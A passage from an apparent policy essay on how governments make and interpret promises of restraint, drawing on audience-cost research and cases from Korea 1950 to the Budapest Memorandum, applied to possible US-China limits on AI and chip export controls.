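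Passing such a law would also signal that the president means to keep the promise, because a president who did not would have little reason to fight for it in Congress. Scholars usually treat commitment and signalling as alternatives (Martin 2010, *International Institutions*), but such a law could do both.

### Do leaders pay for breaking a promise of restraint?

Most research on tied hands concerns audience costs, the domestic political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus used a formal model to study when states need assurances. They argue that threats are useful in most disputes because each side usually prefers a range of compromises to war, and a threat can secure a better one. An assurance is necessary only if war would break out without it.

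Two situations could lead states to fight. In the first, they place too little value on the compromises available. In the second, power is shifting, and a state that expects its rival to become much stronger may fight now because it fears what the rival will demand later. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but know that one of them will later have reason to break it.

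Pauly writes that Kydd and McManus recommend backing an explicit assurance in these situations with audience costs, which are what a leader loses at home for breaking a public promise. Suppose a state would gain 4 by breaking its word later. If its leader would lose 2 at home for doing so, the rival should expect a breach. If the leader would lose 5, the rival can feel safe, provided it can see what the leader stands to lose.

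Kydd and McManus also discuss false assurances, including one from the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. Adolf Hitler said that this region of Czechoslovakia was his last territorial demand in Europe. Czechoslovakia surrendered the region and its border fortifications, and German troops occupied Prague the following March. Few people in Germany could punish Hitler for breaking his word.

Both dangerous situations could arise with AI. A compromise may look worthless if leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will win everything, and a country with much better AI might make demands it cannot make today. Assurances would then be most necessary, but the audience costs of breaking one would have to outweigh an enormous gain. In an ordinary dispute over second-tier chips, the two governments have many compromises available and are unlikely to fight, so on this model neither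 needs much of an assurance to prevent war. China might still want one before accepting a limit.

It is easier to assume that audience costs exist than to measure them, especially for promises of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) point out in *Backing Out Or Backing In?* that Abraham Lincoln pledged not to invade the American South and Woodrow Wilson campaigned for re-election on having kept the US out of war, and that both then went to war. Earlier experiments had tested only how the public treats leaders who threaten force and then do nothing.

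In the summer of 2014 Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the US president had said the country would stay out, and others read that he had threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The invasion went on, and the president either sent troops or did not. Some of those who read that he had changed course were also told that he had received new information and that military experts agreed with him. The table shows how many respondents approved.

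| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who broke a promise to stay out lost 12 points compared with one who had threatened force and used it. The loss for breaking a threat was 22 points. New information nearly eliminated the penalty for the broken promise, leaving a 2-point gap that could easily be due to chance.

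American voters may not reliably enforce a pledge on AI, because a president who reimposed chip controls would almost certainly cite new intelligence about China. Levy and colleagues found that respondents were readier to assume that a president had new information when he broke a promise to stay out of a conflict than when he dropped a threat. The researchers suspect that many people heard "stay out" as "stay out at this time".

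A leader might face a larger political penalty for breaking a more precise promise. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager, 2024) found that presidents can control the size of audience costs through the language they choose. A pledge that gives a date and lists the chips it covers would probably leave less room for excuses than a remark about leaving a rival's AI alone.

Even the 12-point penalty is uncertain. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the country as a whole, though the results looked similar within subgroups. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, reports a 2021 replication that again found a penalty for dropping a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out. Restricting chips is also much less drastic than going to war, and some voters might reward a president for getting tougher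 with China.

The political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) examined international crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of such costs. Leaders avoided threats that clearly committed them, and voters cared more about whether a policy was right than whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard also argue that authoritarian governments that receive threats do not perceive these costs in the way the theory assumes, which matters if the government to be reassured is China's.

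Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser tested a related claim in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), that threats from democracies work better than threats from dictatorships because voters hold leaders to their word. They found no such advantage in Sechser's collection of more than 200 threats since 1918. Both studies concern threats, so neither rules out audience costs for promises. But voters seem to punish broken promises of restraint less than broken threats, so it is hard to see why promises would work better.

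### Pauly's assurance dilemma

Even a leader who would suffer for breaking a promise may fail to reassure a rival, because the same leader also has to make a threat. Pauly's argument about this conflict has four steps:

1. A target gives in only if it believes that it will probably suffer for defying the demand and will probably escape if it complies.
2. It cannot read the other government's mind, so it looks for signs of what that government is able and willing to do.
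3. Many steps that make a threat more believable also make it easier to punish a target that complied, or harder to stop the punishment.
4. These steps therefore weaken the promise of restraint, and may lose more compliance than they gain.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Pauly says the trade-off can be gradual, as when a state builds up its forces and becomes better able to attack whenever it likes, or sudden, as when a leader makes a threat more convincing by giving someone else the power to carry it out.

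He thinks a target may comply without being completely safe from unfair punishment. It will accept more of that risk when the punishment for defiance is worse. In the earlier illustration, the rival complied if *q* was below 0.3. If the loss from punishment doubled to 20, it would comply with *q* as high as 0.45. A harsher threat can therefore help, as long as making it does not raise *q* too much.

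Many bargaining models assume that a state has no reason to punish a target that complied, since punishment also harms the punisher. Pauly gives several reasons why a state might do so anyway.

Some governments are insincere, as Japan was when it kept negotiating with the US in 1941 after it had decided on war. A government may also want to make an example of somebody. When Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the crew's release, to show others what they risked.

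Even a sincere promise of restraint may not be believed if the government uses the same punishment for several demands. In the 1980s South African leaders saw little point in giving way over nuclear weapons, because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. China could likewise see little point in accepting a limit on AI if Washington also used chip controls to punish it over trade, cyber espionage or human rights. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand. For instance, the US could make access to one type of chip depend only on whether China keeps to the AI limit.

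Allies can also ruin a promise. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, and agreed to let it leave. His Native American allies, who had expected plunder as their pay, attacked the retreating column. If the US promised not to restrict Chinese AI, an ally that made essential chip equipment could still impose its own controls. Pauly advises governments to win over or exclude such spoilers, and to do so where the target can see it.

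Finally, a government may change its mind because of what compliance reveals. If China let inspectors check that it was keeping to an AI limit, and they found a much better model than Washington had expected, American officials might demand a lower limit or tighten chip exports, even if they had made their promise in good faith. Pauly suggests telling the target beforehand what the government already knows, so that the target's admissions come as no surprise. Intelligence agencies may object, since this could expose their sources.

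*Stop or I'll Shoot, Comply and I Won't*, Pauly's doctoral thesis (2019), argued that threats and assurances sometimes depend on different conditions, and that strengthening one need not weaken the other. His book treats the trade-off as more general but allows that it is milder in some cases. The survey by Cebul and colleagues supports this, since a record of restraint made China's promise more believable without weakening its threat.

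The mildest case is a threat that loses its force once the target complies. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, gives the example of Turkey, which in 2016 threatened to send Syrian refugees on to Europe unless the European Union gave it money to look after them. Once the money had paid for housing and food in Turkey, the threat was weaker.

One mechanism for AI might be a chip that works normally in small groups but does not run in a cluster above the agreed size. The restriction would not affect a state that kept to the limit, and no official would have to decide whether to lift it. Engineers would have to make the mechanism hard to bypass, and China would have to trust that the chip contained no other restrictions or hidden functions.

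Pauly tested his theory on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and found that concessions were more closely tied to greater trust in the assurance than to greater fear of the threat. All four were weak states facing much stronger ones. He expects promises between equals to be easier to believe, because each can retaliate if the other cheats. China can retaliate far more effectively than any of the four, so the dilemma may be less severe for Washington than his cases suggest.

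### Who has to keep the promise

A promise by the United States may be only a statement by one president. Several other people could restart a restriction without consulting him, so the rival has to worry about all of them.

| Who could restart it | How | What might reassure the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Order new controls or sabotage | A specific public pledge, or compensation for a breach |
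| Congress | Pass a law requiring controls | Support from leaders of both parties, or a power for the president to waive the controls |
| An export agency | Write a new rule or stop approving licences | Published criteria and a deadline for decisions |
| The next president | Cancel the policy | A statute or treaty that takes time and votes to undo |

Congress has overridden presidential policy before. The Reagan administration tried to separate its nuclear demands on South Africa from the dispute over apartheid until Congress passed sweeping sanctions. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia, giving itself at least 30 days to vote on any changes. Such laws make punishment more certain, but they also make it harder for a president to promise sanctions relief. Pauly recommends that Congress let presidents waive sanctions.

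Agencies' habits can undermine a promise of restraint. From 2009 to 2019, the US Treasury added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its sanctions lists as it removed. Pauly proposes a separate office whose staff would work only on lifting sanctions. Chip controls may need something similar, because a promise to approve sales is worth little if applications go unanswered. An agency can also get around a narrow promise, as with the November 2026 rule on rented computing power.

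Officials who contradict one another make their government's promises harder to believe. In 2017 a North Korean official said he could not understand how two members of the US cabinet could disagree so openly with President Trump. A Chinese official might be similarly confused if the White House promised steady chip sales while the Commerce Department hinted at new limits.

The next president is the hardest to bind. Audience costs fall on the leader who made the promise, and a successor who campaigned against it may gain votes by breaking it. Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear agreement, and in 2018 he reimposed the sanctions that Obama had waived under it. Chinese officials know that Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his personal promise of a ten-year limit covers only the years before then.

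A Chinese pledge would raise a different problem. Xi Jinping faces no opposition legislature or election, so he can more easily make his officials comply. But fewer people could hold him to the pledge if he changed his mind.

A promise is also easier to believe if a government can keep it by doing nothing. Pauly points out that a promise not to attack meets this condition, whereas sanctions are usually in force during negotiations, so a government must act to lift them. A promise to end the ban on advanced chips would thus be harder to believe than a promise not to bomb a data centre, because officials would have to agree to lift the ban and then do it. One remedy is to give the restriction an expiry date. If a chip control lapsed after two years unless Congress renewed it, people who wanted to keep punishing a complying rival would need enough votes to renew it.

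## How ambiguous assurances are read in crises

A leader who fully intends to keep a promise of restraint may still mislead a rival who takes it to mean more, or less, than the leader meant. If an American president told China, "We will not stand in the way of your AI," Chinese officials would have to guess how much the president was promising.

If a US president made a vague promise not to restrict China's AI development, Chinese leaders would not know what it covers or how long it lasts. Bombing a data centre would clearly break it, but a ban on chip sales might not. The promise might last until the next crisis or until the end of the president's term. It might depend on a condition the president left out, such as China keeping to a limit on training runs. It might bind the whole US government and allies that make chip equipment, or only the president.

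Governments have left gaps like these in real promises. Before the 2003 Iraq War, the Bush administration demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could then stay in power, as the political scientist Robert Jervis complained in an article that Cebul and colleagues quote. That year Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme, after repeatedly seeking assurances that the US would not press for regime change. In 2011 the US intervened against him in a civil war, and Cebul and colleagues think it arguably broke its word. Whether it did depends on how long both sides expected the assurance to last, and on whether it covered a war between Gaddafi and his own people.

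### How a receiver fills the gaps

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the standard work on how leaders misread one another, Jervis argued that officials fit ambiguous information to what they already believe. He thought this was often reasonable, because nobody can make sense of unclear evidence without some idea of what it is likely to mean. But it can lead a friendly and a hostile government to draw opposite conclusions from the same statement.

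To illustrate with invented numbers, take the earlier rival that respects a limit only if it puts *q*, the chance of punishment despite compliance, below 0.3. It hears a promise not to "interfere" with its AI. It would put *q* at 0.1 if the promise covers chip sales as well as attacks, and at 0.5 if it covers only attacks. A trusting rival that thinks the broad meaning 75% likely arrives at 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it complies. A suspicious rival that thinks the broad meaning only 25% likely arrives at 0.4 and defies the limit, even if it is equally sure that the speaker is sincere.

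Jervis found only weak evidence that leaders hear what they want to hear, and he thought that expectations explained many of the supposed examples. Wishes probably matter more when a government has to choose an official interpretation, as the US and Russia did in November 1994.

Ukraine's parliament voted 301 to 8 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its resolution also declared the country an owner of nuclear arms. Pifer (2011) recalls in *The Trilateral Process* that State Department lawyers thought they could accept this as a decision to join without nuclear weapons, but Russia's foreign ministry refused to. The Americans wanted to complete a deal at a summit less than three weeks away, which must have made the generous interpretation more attractive. Ukraine eventually attached a diplomatic note stating that it was joining as a state without nuclear weapons, and negotiators agreed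 on the wording only hours before the ceremony.

Receivers also check words against actions. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals, whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, from indices, which are evidence that the receiver thinks the sender cannot easily manipulate. Receivers often treat troop movements as indices, though these can mislead too. Jervis found that people tend to see another government as more united and deliberate than it is. They may therefore treat a general's unauthorised remark, or a routine decision by one agency, as part of a plan.

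Assurances are harder to interpret when the sender is also speaking to other audiences. A president who promises restraint to a rival may talk tough to voters the next day, and the rival has to decide which statement reflects policy. The president may not notice the problem because, according to Jervis, people who know what they meant to say tend to assume they have said it clearly.

### Why governments leave promises vague

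Vague wording can make an agreement possible. In September 1990, negotiators were about to sign a treaty on German unification that barred foreign troops from being stationed or "deployed" in what had been East Germany, but they could not agree on whether "deployed" covered military exercises. They saved the treaty by adding a note that left the German government to interpret the word in a "reasonable and responsible way".

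Vagueness also helps leaders politically, because a president can tell a rival that he means to be restrained and tell Congress that he has conceded nothing. Trump has called for "minimal" guardrails on AI without defining the term, which leaves him similar flexibility.

A broad promise may protect the rival better than a specific one. If the US had promised not to "hold back" Chinese AI, rather than only to leave chip exports alone, its November 2026 rule on rented computing power would have looked like a breach.

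When an assurance is ambiguous, the two sides may understand it differently without realizing it. They usually discover this in a crisis, when they have little time to talk, and each then has reason to think the other cheated. Vague wording also gives an excuse to a government that wants to break its promise.

Governments can get political cover without being vague by putting exact terms in private letters. In January 1994, Ukraine was ready to hand over all its nuclear warheads by 1 June 1996, but for domestic reasons did not want to publish the date. Russia was willing to compensate Ukraine for weapons it had already returned, but feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. Pifer describes how the Americans proposed that the presidents put these commitments in private letters and leave them out of the public statement. Both commitments were clear to the governments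 that had to carry them out. But voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they have never heard of, so this method gives up most of the audience costs.

### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the US led a United Nations force to defend South Korea. On 29 June, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the US was acting solely to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion. On 1 September, President Harry Truman said in a radio address that the US wanted no territory in Asia and that he hoped the Chinese people would not be misled into fighting the UN.

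Chinese leaders had reasons to doubt these statements. In June Truman had sent the US Navy to the Taiwan Strait, which prevented the Communists from finishing their civil war. In August the American commander in Korea, Douglas MacArthur, publicly argued that Taiwan was militarily valuable. Truman made him withdraw the statement, but a Chinese reader who assumed that US officials coordinated their public statements could easily have taken it as policy.

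In September the UN force defeated the North Korean army in the South, and on 7 October American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas. Acheson's description of the war's purpose was now out of date. Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai had warned the Indian ambassador a few days earlier that China would intervene if the Americans crossed. China sent troops into Korea on 19 October. The clearest American assurance came only on 16 November, when Truman said the US had "never at any time entertained any intention to carry hostilities into China". Nine days later the Chinese launched a huge offensive that drove the UN force out of the North.

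The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued in a 1992 article, quoted by Cebul and colleagues, that the crossing convinced Mao Zedong of America's aggressive intent and led him to dismiss its later promises. Mao came to think war with the US was inevitable. In the terms used earlier, he put the risk of war if China stayed out about as high as the risk if it fought.

The assurance left unclear how long it would last, since Acheson had not said that his aim would change if the war went well. It also left out troop movements near China. Truman promised not to attack the country, but he had not promised to keep American troops away from its border.

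Historians disagree about whether a better assurance would have worked. Chen Jian, in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), gave more weight to Mao's revolutionary ambitions. Others stress his need for Stalin's trust. According to *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2018), Goncharov thinks Mao chose to fight even without Soviet air support because he feared for China's own security, since staying out might give Stalin an excuse to abandon China in a later war with the Americans. An American promise could hardly have removed that fear.

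Historians also cannot be sure that Mao had decided to send troops before the Americans crossed the 38th parallel. Christensen drew on Mao's telegrams, and in one dated 2 October, which the Chinese government published, Mao told Stalin that he would send troops. But in a message from about the same time, later found in Russian archives, Mao declined for the moment.

American officials had to interpret Chinese threats, as Mao had to interpret American assurances. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, found that many of these officials concluded China would stay out of a full-scale war, but even those who doubted it would intervene grew more worried as warnings and intelligence came in. A small minority in the State Department was already concerned about sending UN troops into North Korea. But Acheson was convinced that the Chinese could not honestly have doubted the UN's peaceful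 intentions, and Jervis cited him as a sender who overestimated how clear his message was.

### Cuba, 1962 and 1970

In October 1962 the US discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and set up a naval blockade. On 27 October President John F. Kennedy offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a deal in a letter. The Soviets would remove the missiles under UN supervision and bring no more. Once there were "adequate arrangements through the United Nations" to ensure this, the US would lift the blockade and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba".

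Kennedy promised to give an assurance later that the US would not invade Cuba, if the Soviets met a condition. In his reply the next day, Khrushchev dropped the condition and treated the assurance as already given. He also extended it to more countries, welcoming Kennedy's statement that neither the US nor other countries in the Western Hemisphere would invade. Kennedy had written only that he was confident the others would be prepared to make the same promise.

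Fidel Castro had taken no part in the exchange and refused to let inspectors into Cuba. The Americans photographed the missile sites from the air instead, and Soviet crews uncovered missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American planes and ships could count them. At a press conference on 20 November, Kennedy said that the Cuban government had not yet let the UN verify the removal of all offensive weapons. He said there would be peace in the Caribbean if offensive weapons stayed out under adequate verification and if Cuba did not export "aggressive Communist purposes", a condition that had not been in his letter.

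Kennedy never formally promised not to invade Cuba, but the US did not invade. It continued to attack Cuba in ways that such a promise would not have covered, including a new sabotage programme that Kennedy approved in June 1963.

On 4 August 1970 a Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, asked President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, whether the US-Soviet understanding on Cuba still held. Kissinger found no single text that set out its terms. On 7 August he replied that it was still in force and defined it: the Soviets would put no offensive weapons in Cuba, and the US would not use military force to change the Cuban government.

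Within weeks, American reconnaissance planes photographed what looked like a base for Soviet submarines at the Cuban port of Cienfuegos. The Americans objected that a base would violate the 1962 understanding. In October the Soviet government denied building one and confirmed that it would keep to the understanding, so eight years after the crisis the two governments agreed on roughly what they had promised.

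It is unclear how much Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba restrained the US, because after 1962 an invasion would have meant fighting Soviet troops, and by the mid-1960s the US was at war in Vietnam. Historians also argue about how much the promise mattered to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy had told the Soviet ambassador that the US would remove its missiles from Turkey, an offer the administration kept secret, so the promise was only part of what the Soviets received.

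### Baghdad, July 1990

In July 1990 Iraq massed troops near its border with Kuwait during a dispute over oil production, debts and territory. On 24 July a reporter asked State Department spokesperson Margaret Tutwiler whether the US had any agreement to defend Kuwait. According to MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991), she answered that it had no defence treaty and "no special defense or security commitments to Kuwait". She also said the US would support the self-defence of its friends in the Gulf.

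The next day Saddam Hussein summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie. She had no time to consult Washington beforehand, according to a chronology declassified by the US Department of Defense (1996). She therefore relied on standing policy, which was that countries should settle border disputes peacefully (ADST, *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie*, 2016).

The Iraqi government later released what it called a transcript, and The New York Times printed parts of it in *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990). In this version, Glaspie said the US had "no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts" and gave Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait as an example. The State Department declined to comment on the document's accuracy.

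Glaspie's own cable, which WikiLeaks later published, confirms part of this. She reported telling Saddam that the US took no position on "these Arab affairs". But she also reported asking him what his troops were doing on the border, and telling him that the US could never excuse settling disputes by other than peaceful means. Cole (2011), in *Glaspie Memo Vindicates Her, Shows Saddam's Thinking*, argues that the cable shows she did not give Saddam a green light.

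None of the accounts is fully reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Did Non-Meeting of Minds Result in War?* compared their versions of Glaspie's remarks about a television interview with Saddam. In the Iraqi transcript, she called the interview "cheap and unjust". She told Congress that the Iraqis had altered her words and that she had criticised only the editing. Her cable, however, was close to the Iraqi version. The point is minor, but the similarity suggests that the Iraqis did not simply invent the transcript.

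In both versions, Glaspie does not tell Saddam what the US would do if he attacked, and she had no instructions that would have let her. Taking no position on where a border should run is quite different from taking no position on an invasion, and she evidently thought her remark about peaceful means made this clear.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August. Critics in the US blamed Glaspie, and Congressman Lee Hamilton charged that public statements like Tutwiler's had openly invited Saddam to attack. There is little evidence that Saddam took the American statements as permission. His troops were in place before he met Glaspie, and at that meeting he complained of feeling betrayed because the US had sent warships to the Gulf for manoeuvres. His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later told American television that Glaspie had said nothing unusual and that Iraq had expected American hostility. Aziz had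 reason to deny that his government had been naive, but his account fits Saddam's complaint.

Glaspie also received an ambiguous assurance. Saddam told her he had promised the Egyptian president that nothing would happen before Iraqi and Kuwaiti negotiators met, which left open what Iraq would do if the talks failed. She judged his wish for a peaceful settlement sincere and recommended that Washington ease off its public criticism. The negotiators met in Saudi Arabia, the talks failed, and Iraq invaded within a day or so.

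### "Not one inch", February 1990

By early 1990 East and West Germany were moving quickly towards unification. West Germany belonged to NATO, and East Germany to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. On 9 February US Secretary of State James Baker went to Moscow to discuss a united Germany's alliance membership with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

According to the Soviet record, the Gorbachev Foundation's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker, February 9, 1990*, Baker said that if American troops stayed in Germany under NATO, the Soviet Union and other European countries needed a guarantee that "not an inch of NATO's present military jurisdiction" would extend to the east. He later asked Gorbachev to choose between a united Germany outside NATO, without American troops, and one within it, with a guarantee that NATO would not move east of its present boundary. Gorbachev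 said that the Soviet leadership would think it over, but that any broadening of the NATO zone was unacceptable, and Baker replied, "We agree with that."

This exchange contains all four kinds of ambiguity:

- "East" could have meant East Germany, which was the subject of the conversation, or everything beyond it. The Warsaw Pact still existed, and neither man raised the possibility of Poland or Hungary joining NATO.
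- Baker gave no indication of how long the guarantee would last.
- He seemed to offer it in return for Soviet acceptance of a united Germany in NATO. Gorbachev did not accept that day and said it was impossible to draw a conclusion yet.
- Baker spoke for one member of a 16-member alliance and admitted that he did not yet have West Germany's agreement to his plan for the negotiations.

West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl was no clearer the next day, when he told Gorbachev that NATO should not expand "the sphere of its activities", according to a Soviet record published by the National Security Archive.

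The White House soon dropped Baker's formula, because bringing a united Germany into NATO required moving the alliance's jurisdiction east. The September treaty limited foreign troops and nuclear weapons in the former East Germany but did not cover other countries. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Russian leaders have since accused the West of breaking its word.

*The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) points out that President George H. W. Bush, his national security adviser and Baker all denied that NATO membership for other Warsaw Pact countries had even come up. The National Security Archive has argued from newer documents that Baker's remark was part of a "cascade of assurances" about Soviet security that lasted into 1991, as History News Network's *Documents show Gorbachev was assured US wouldn't expand NATO* reports. According to Raam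 op Rusland's *Did NATO Cheat on Russia?*, the Archive's historians Svetlana Savranskaya and Tom Blanton do not claim that there was a concrete promise. They think Western leaders led the Soviet Union to believe they would respect its security.

Both sides of the dispute over NATO expansion can quote Gorbachev. In a 2014 interview he said that expansion had not been discussed in 1990, but also that it violated the spirit of the assurances he had received. The two statements are compatible if he thought the assurances covered Soviet security in general rather than specific countries. The record of 9 February 1990 does not show a pledge about Poland, but it also does not support the claim that Russian complaints are baseless.

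Gorbachev never asked for a written pledge, according to the Soviet record's editors. He was well placed to ask that spring, with several hundred thousand troops in East Germany and a legal say in unification. A request would at least have forced the Americans to explain what they meant by "east".

### Budapest, 1994

After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. The Ukrainian government was willing to give them up, but wanted money for the uranium in them, help paying to dismantle missiles, and protection against Russia.

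Ukraine asked for a security guarantee, and in July 1993 its deputy foreign minister proposed a treaty. Pifer, who was part of the American negotiating team, writes that US officials pushed back hard. They would offer only "assurances". CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024) explains that the word "guarantee" suggested a commitment that might need the Senate's approval and implied a readiness to use military force. Ukrainian diplomats understood the difference. Budjeryn's *Security for Disarmament* (2018) introduces documents from their earnest but unsuccessful effort to get a legally binding American commitment.

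Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance". In January 1994, while officials compared the three language versions of a preliminary statement, the Americans read into the negotiating record that "guarantee", wherever it appeared in the Ukrainian or Russian text, was to have the sense of the English "assurance". The other delegations confirmed this, but a Ukrainian citizen reading the text would still have seen the word for a guarantee. The same problem persists in the United Nations' *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession* (1994), which treats all three versions of the final document as authentic and has *garanties* in its French title.

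The US, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine on 5 December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to use economic coercion to gain advantages over it. These promises were fairly precise, but the memorandum left vague how the US and Britain would respond if Russia broke them.

The signatories promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Even that promise seems to apply only to aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used". For other disputes they agreed to consult, a provision that Pifer says was very important to Kyiv. American officials had told the Ukrainians that the US would act if Russia violated its commitments but would not send troops. The two sides did not discuss what the US would do instead, because neither foresaw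 the later attacks.

Ukraine had handed over its last nuclear warheads by 1 June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. In March 2014, President Vladimir Putin argued that if a revolution had taken place in Ukraine, it had created a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. His argument shifted the dispute from borders to whom the Budapest Memorandum protected. Nothing in the memorandum supports such an exception, but clearer wording would probably not have stopped him.

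The US gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid in the three years to the end of 2024. CISAC considers this consistent with what American officials had said in the 1990s, but thinks the US should have done more. Ukraine's foreign minister was harsher, saying that his country no longer trusted "empty pledges", as Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* reported.

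Governments and scholars also dispute how much weight the memorandum carried. Kyiv treated it as a treaty in practice and registered it with the UN in October 2014, after losing Crimea. Russia and some Western scholars have played it down, according to Lawfare. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) stresses the other things Ukraine received for its deteriorating warheads, including reactor fuel, debt relief and international standing. Ukrainian officials had also looked into keeping some of the weapons and found that it would cost billions of dollars. They may well have accepted a weak promise because they had no better option, rather than because they believed it.

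In *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, Hoffman argues that the failure of the Budapest Memorandum should end the use of such assurances to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But he points out that Belarus and Kazakhstan made an identical deal on the same day. Russia has not invaded either, so the wording alone cannot explain what happened to Ukraine.

In 2013 Belarus accused the US of imposing sanctions in breach of its promise in the Budapest Memorandum not to use economic coercion. The US embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding and that the sanctions were consistent with it anyway. A US promise not to use economic pressure against Chinese AI could lead to a similar dispute over chip controls, because Washington usually describes them as a security measure.

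### When vague assurances held

| Case | Main gap in the assurance | How the receiver took it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Whether China would be safe once UN troops moved north | Mao probably discounted it | China entered the war |
| Cuba, 1962 | Whether it applied without UN inspections | Moscow treated it as valid and asked again in 1970 | The US did not invade |
| Baghdad, 1990 | Whether American neutrality extended to the use of force | Saddam may have seen it as permission, but the evidence is thin | Iraq invaded Kuwait |
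| NATO, 1990 | Whether "east" went beyond Germany | Gorbachev did not ask for it in writing, and later leaders claimed a broad promise | NATO expanded from 1999 |
| Budapest, 1994 | What the US and Britain would do after a breach | Kyiv wanted more but signed | Russia attacked in 2014 and 2022 |

Only the American assurance against invading Cuba clearly held, even though the Soviets never met the condition Kennedy had attached to it. Each side could easily see whether the other was keeping its part, because American planes could photograph missile sites and nobody could hide an invasion. Neither government wanted another crisis, and the Soviets asked about the terms when they became unsure of them. Gorbachev could easily have asked what the assurances he received in 1990 meant.

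Saddam is the only one of these leaders who may have taken a vague statement as permission. If he did, the absence of a clear threat misled him more than a promise of safety. In the earlier model, Glaspie's remark would have lowered *p*, Saddam's estimate of the chance of punishment if he attacked, without changing *q*. A vague statement of restraint seems riskiest when the sender does not repeat which actions it will still punish.

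During the Korean War in 1950, Mao apparently discounted American assurances because an American army was moving towards his border when they were made. Ukrainian leaders also doubted the assurances in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, but they signed it. A rival's acceptance of a vague pledge on AI would therefore be poor evidence that it believed the pledge.

These five cases cannot show how often vague assurances fail. Most are remembered because they ended badly or led to bitter arguments, and historians write less about assurances that quietly worked. Each outcome also has several possible causes, and much of the evidence about what leaders thought comes from people with reputations to defend. The cases are more useful for refuting simple rules, such as that an assurance needs settled wording to last (Cuba) or that a signed text is always enough (Budapest).

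All five cases also concerned armies, missiles or borders. An invasion is easy to recognise, but American and Chinese officials could argue for years about whether a new licence rule for cloud computing had "stood in the way" of China's AI.

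## What Washington and Beijing have said about AI limits and chip controls

American and Chinese officials have made many statements about how far they will go in restricting each other's technology, but none of those covered below is an explicit promise to leave the other country's AI development alone. The most specific statements suspended particular trade measures until a fixed date, and both governments have largely kept to them. The vaguer statements did little to prevent new restrictions.

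### How "tailored" controls grew

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred companies from selling most advanced AI chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in April 2023 that the controls were "tailored measures" and not the "technology blockade" that Beijing called them. Other American officials denied wanting to contain China or hold back its economy.

Sullivan described a purpose but did not name any chip that China would always be able to buy. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the ban to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. In December 2024 it restricted more chipmaking equipment and memory chips, and the diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to much of the world. Officials could defend each step as closing a gap in a narrow policy, but Chinese companies had come to depend on those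 gaps.

The controls may have had a broader purpose from the start. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller writes that US officials already believed in 2022 that having the leading AI companies and the most data centres would strengthen American power, especially against China. If so, Chinese officials had little reason to expect the controls to stay narrow as AI became more important.

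Beijing responded to the December 2024 restrictions by banning exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. Each government could now hurt the other's chip industry.

### The truce of October 2025

In September 2025 the US began applying the export limits on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries as well. A month later China answered with broad limits of its own on rare-earth exports, and both governments shelved these measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US until 27 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025).

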